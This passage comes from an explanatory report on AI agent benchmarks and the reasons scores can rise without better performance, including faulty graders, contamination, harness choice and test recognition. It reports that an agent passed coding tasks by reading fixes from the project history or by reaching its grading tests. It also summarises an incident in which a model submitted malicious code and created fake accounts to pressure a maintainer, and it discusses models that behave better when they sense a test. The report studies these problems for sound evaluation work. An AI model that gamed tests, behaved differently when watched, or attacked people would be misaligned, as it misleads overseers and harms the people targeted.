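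The simulated user may also affect some agents' consistency more than others'. In 1,000 conversations per model, the audit flagged about 9 unsound user messages for Claude Opus 5 and about 53 for GPT-5.4. If each message had caused a different, randomly chosen attempt to fail, an otherwise perfect agent's pass^20 could have been at most 83% at Claude Opus 5's rate and 34% at GPT-5.4's. The real effect is probably much smaller, because human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked, and an unsound message doesn't always cause a failure. Still, it could explain part of the gap between the two models.

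Confusion caused by simulated users can't explain all inconsistency, because agents also vary on tasks without them. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, GPT-5.4 averaged 93.9% but solved only 88.4% of the problems in all five attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged slightly less, 93.3%, but solved 92.7% of the problems in all five.

The test should also include some variation in the user, because real customers don't all phrase a request alike. Yao and colleagues intended pass^k to show whether an agent can handle different conversations with the same underlying meaning. An agent deserves the lower score if it fails because a customer wrote "the 14th" instead of "14 May", but not if it fails because the customer gave a false booking number that no real customer's records would contain.

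To separate an agent's own failures from those caused by the simulated user or the software, an evaluator could review the conversations and rerun those in which the user broke its instructions or the software failed. Starting with tasks that had 18 or 19 successes takes the least work, since one or two reruns can change their result. The evaluator also has to review successful attempts, because a simulated user that reveals a detail too early can turn a failure into a success. Rerunning only the failures would make every agent look more consistent than it is.

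## How scores can rise without better performance

Suppose a hotel tests its agent in spring and the agent's successor in autumn. The score rises from 60% to 70%, but real guests get no better service. If the difference is too large to be chance, one or more of these causes may explain it:

| Cause | What could have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty task or grader | The evaluator repaired a check that had rejected good work, or the successor benefits from one that accepts bad work | Run both agents on the same version and read attempts that passed |
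| Exposure to the test | The successor saw the tasks or answers in training, or found them during the test | Compare its scores on old and new tasks |
| Training on similar worlds | The successor practised in invented hotels with similar tools and checks | Try a test that other people built differently |
| A favourable harness | New prompts, memory or limits suit the successor | Run both agents in the same harness |
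| Recognising the test | The successor takes more care when it notices that the hotel is invented | Vary how realistic the test looks |

### Faulty tasks and graders

A score measures ability only if both the task and the grader are sound. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call these conditions task validity and outcome validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

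Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks. For example, an evaluator must confirm that nothing from one attempt remains for the next, and that the grader also compares records that should stay the same. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table gives some of the errors they measured.

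| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | In 38% of tasks, unchanged records count as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can reach the tests that grade it | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (programming) | The test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Lenient text matching and an unvalidated LLM judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
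| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

In the τ-bench tasks that an idle agent passes, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should stay unchanged in these tasks, so the grader passes an agent that does nothing as well as one that properly refuses. The idle agent scored 38%, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

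τ-bench scores are hard to interpret because an agent that does nothing would pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%. An agent that reads the policy and refuses deserves its pass, so not every score is 38 points too high. But if an agent passes 25 tasks, including those 19, it has completed only 6 of the other 31, or 19%. A new version of the agent could also raise its score just by refusing more requests. ThinkingBox reduces this problem because its checks must reject an agent that does nothing, so even a refusal has to leave some trace, such as an updated support ticket.

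Other benchmarks are even easier to game. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at Berkeley got near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

Scores can also rise because someone repairs faults that had caused good work to fail. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line. They released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, although the agents hadn't changed. The ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A company that compared an old agent's score on version 2.0 with a new agent's score on version 2.1 could easily mistake the repairs for progress.

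Microsoft found similar faults in November 2026. In *Iteratively improving public benchmarks*, Wu and Jiang (2026) examined failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE, another programming test, and flagged 22 tasks.

| Main cause | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the grader | 6 | 4 |
| Ambiguous task, or one that is hard to evaluate | 5 | 4 |
| Test environment | 1 | 2 |
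| Total | 12 | 10 |

The Microsoft team submitted repairs where nobody else had, and it meets regularly with the benchmarks' maintainers. Terminal-Bench's maintainers decide whether each reported fault is real and make their repairs in public. Wu and Jiang looked at failures, so their audit was more likely to find graders that reject good work than graders that accept bad work. Repairs based on it will therefore mostly raise scores.

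OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that wrote only correct code but failed all of these flawed tasks would score no more than about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so better programming could raise scores only slightly.

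### Exposure to the test

Contamination means that a model was trained on a test's tasks or answers. Once a benchmark is public, its contents can spread across the web and into later models' training data. OpenAI gave contamination as its other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

An agent can also find answers during the test. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, analyzed a rival test called SWE-Bench Pro. Each task's environment included the project's full history, which contained the correct fix. Datacurve found that Claude had passed some tasks by reading the fix.

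In a simulated workplace, the leaks that would help a model most are the expected final records and the facts that an agent is supposed to look up. Microsoft publishes ThinkingBox's tasks and checks, so later models may train on them. A model that had memorized the quiet-room task might not need to search to establish that a support ticket existed. Its score would rise without it getting any better at finding tickets for real guests.

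Prior exposure to a task's solution doesn't always inflate a score. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a test where an agent must rebuild a program it can run but not read. Models may have seen the original source code in training, but Vetto points out that they may still be unable to recall it from the program's behaviour alone. To measure the effect of exposure, an evaluator needs new tasks as difficult as the old ones, and generated tasks are hard to match for difficulty.

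### Reinforcement learning on ThinkingBox's checks

A model can also practise for a test without seeing any of its tasks. Training on ThinkingBox's checks gave Qwen3.8-27B this kind of practice and raised the number of tasks it always passed from 38 to 107. The model made eight attempts at each training task, and the training method made the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model could learn nothing from a group of attempts that all passed or all failed, so Li and colleagues chose 187 tasks that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed before training. Each of the 50 training steps used 18 groups of eight attempts, so each task came up about five times on average.

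Kundu and Milletari describe the training tasks as "outside the benchmark", and Li and colleagues also state that the training tasks didn't overlap with the 507 test tasks. So the gain can't come from memorising the training tasks' answers.

The training tasks still had much in common with the test. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), an article on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, found two conflicting descriptions. In a joint announcement, Microsoft and Hugging Face called the benchmark "out-of-distribution", meaning it differed in kind from the training tasks. But in the README for the training code, the developers described new tasks from the same workflow domains and did not call the benchmark out-of-distribution.

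Li and colleagues' account fits the README better. Training used the same system of tools, simulated users and graders as the benchmark. One important difference was that GPT-5 Chat played the customer in training and GPT-5.4-mini did in the test, so the gain doesn't depend on the habits of a single simulated user. Outsiders can't measure how similar the tasks are, because Microsoft has published only 39 examples, not the 187 tasks it used.

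The gains also varied between domains. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed before and after training for Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which Microsoft trained with a lighter method on its own selection of tasks.

| Domain | Qwen3.8-27B before | Qwen3.8-27B after | Qwen3.5-9B before | Qwen3.5-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.0 | 67.9 | 19.9 | 41.9 |
| Hotels | 53.4 | 62.7 | 4.7 | 15.4 |
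| Car insurance | 47.9 | 56.5 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Bank IT | 47.9 | 62.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Consulting IT and HR | 45.7 | 54.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| All tasks | 51.7 | 60.8 | 5.7 | 13.3 |

The larger model improved most at the bank and least in retail. The smaller one improved by 22 points in retail and by about one point at the bank and the consulting firm. Because the gain varied this much among five domains in the same test, a hospital can't assume it would get the average gain of nine points.

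Qwen3.8-27B probably became more dependable at this kind of office work in worlds built like ThinkingBox. It may have learned general habits, such as checking for approval before it acts. It may also have learned conventions of the test, such as how these fictional companies want tickets closed. *Learning on the Job* (2025) addresses a similar uncertainty for reasoning tasks, where a model can gain points just by learning the expected answer format. It introduces a measure that gives a lower bound on how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

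The simplest way to check an agent's gain is to test it with different tools and rules. Surge AI, which sells training data, trained a model in simulated workplaces and tested it on increasingly different tasks. Its score rose by 17.3 points on new tasks from the same collection, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Szot and colleagues' trained model likewise gained far more on new SynthAPI tasks than on AppWorld. The tests differ in starting score and difficulty, so these figures don't measure exactly how much of the skill carries over. Still, both results are good reasons not to expect the full ThinkingBox gain at a real company.

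The training also affects comparisons with other models. The trained Qwen3.8-27B scored 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%, but it had practised in ThinkingBox's worlds, and nothing suggests that GPT-6 Astra had. The comparison shows that practice is effective, but it doesn't show that the smaller model would do better in an unfamiliar office.

### The effect of the harness

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in the standard one. The model was the same, so the difference of almost 30 points came from the harness. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

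The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). That was about nine points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the same harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 21 points if each model's highest reported score is used instead.

A higher score with an adapted harness can reflect real ability that a standard harness hides, for instance by discarding notes the model needs later. A company that will use the adapted harness at work should test with it. But a company that wants to know whether a new model is better than an old one has to test both in the same harness, or test each in both harnesses.

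ThinkingBox gives every agent the same instructions and tools, but its settings can still favor some models. Li and colleagues ran most of the models they accessed online at medium reasoning effort, with at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per reply. A higher limit might move a model that benefits from longer reasoning up several places in the ranking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on such settings.

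Models can also become used to one harness during training. NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking* recommends training a programming agent in several harnesses so that it doesn't overfit to one set of tools and prompts. NVIDIA validated the agent in only one of them, so the results don't show how well it handles a change of harness.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. It might follow a refund policy more carefully when its actions appear to be monitored, which would make its score too high. Or it might take risks when the customer appears to be fictional, which would make its score too low.

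*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks didn't fall. This is some evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, though it may not have believed what the institute told it.

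Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also described the situation as a test more often. They may be safer, or they may behave better when they identify a situation as a possible test. The two trends alone can't distinguish these explanations. The count of mentions is also only a minimum for how often models identify a possible test, because they can do so without mentioning it.

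Synthetic workplaces contain many clues that the agent is being tested. One ThinkingBox customer has an email address at example.com, a domain reserved for examples, and simulated users often close a conversation with the same stock phrase. An evaluator could run each task with these clues and again with ordinary addresses and more varied replies, then compare how often the agent breaks a rule. The tools, policy and relevant records would have to stay the same. Adding thousands of database rows for realism, for example, would make the task harder, so a lower score wouldn't show that the agent had recognised the easier version as a test.

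### Defences and their limits

The easiest defence is the pair of runs that SynthAPI uses as a filter, in which an agent that does nothing must fail and a correct solution must pass. According to Vetto, ProgramBench applies the same principle to each generated check, which must pass the original program and fail a dummy one. Both runs can miss a faulty grader, so evaluators can add other trivial agents, such as one that refuses every request and records the refusal, or one that copies the whole database into its reply. Zhu and colleagues found that the database-copying agent would pass a further 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

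Separating the grader from the agent prevents the agent from reading or changing the checks. The OpenEnv version of ThinkingBox keeps both the checks and login details out of the agent's reach. The test in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes further by having one agent improve a scientific model without access to the final test data, while a separate agent calculates the score with standard code. Separation doesn't help if the grader is wrong or if the model learned the answers in training.

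Private tasks reduce the risk of contamination, but outsiders can't inspect them. Wu and Jiang could audit DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench because the tasks were public. Private tasks may also be exposed during testing, because an evaluator who tests a model online has to send them to the company that runs it.

Replacing or rewriting old tasks makes memorised answers less useful. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2026) proposes turning existing benchmark tasks into more realistic variants. But if only the wording changes, a model that remembers the solution may still benefit. Entirely new tasks avoid that problem but introduce new faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer alternative to SWE-bench Verified, are broken.

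Reading transcripts can reveal faults that nobody thought to check for, and evaluators can start with surprising results. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one kind of task in a cybersecurity test and traced this to a shortcut in the environment. When they removed the shortcut, success rates fell by 10%. Evaluators have to read successful attempts as well as failures, because attempts that use a shortcut are scored as passes.

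Reading every transcript is seldom practical. At five minutes each, one model's 10,140 ThinkingBox attempts would take 845 hours to read. Reading a sample takes less time but can miss rare faults. If 2% of an agent's passes are undeserved, a random sample of 30 passes has a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. *Automating ML for Science* compares a language model's verdicts with human judgment, then uses the model to inspect every attempt. Transcripts are less useful for detecting contamination, because a model that remembers an answer may look like one that worked it out.

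Evaluators can also disclose known faults so that readers can allow for them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is less precise because it rests on fewer tasks. Princeton's corrected version of τ-bench, for example, retains 26 airline tasks. If an agent with a true success rate of 60% attempts each one once, its score has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 70% could easily be chance.
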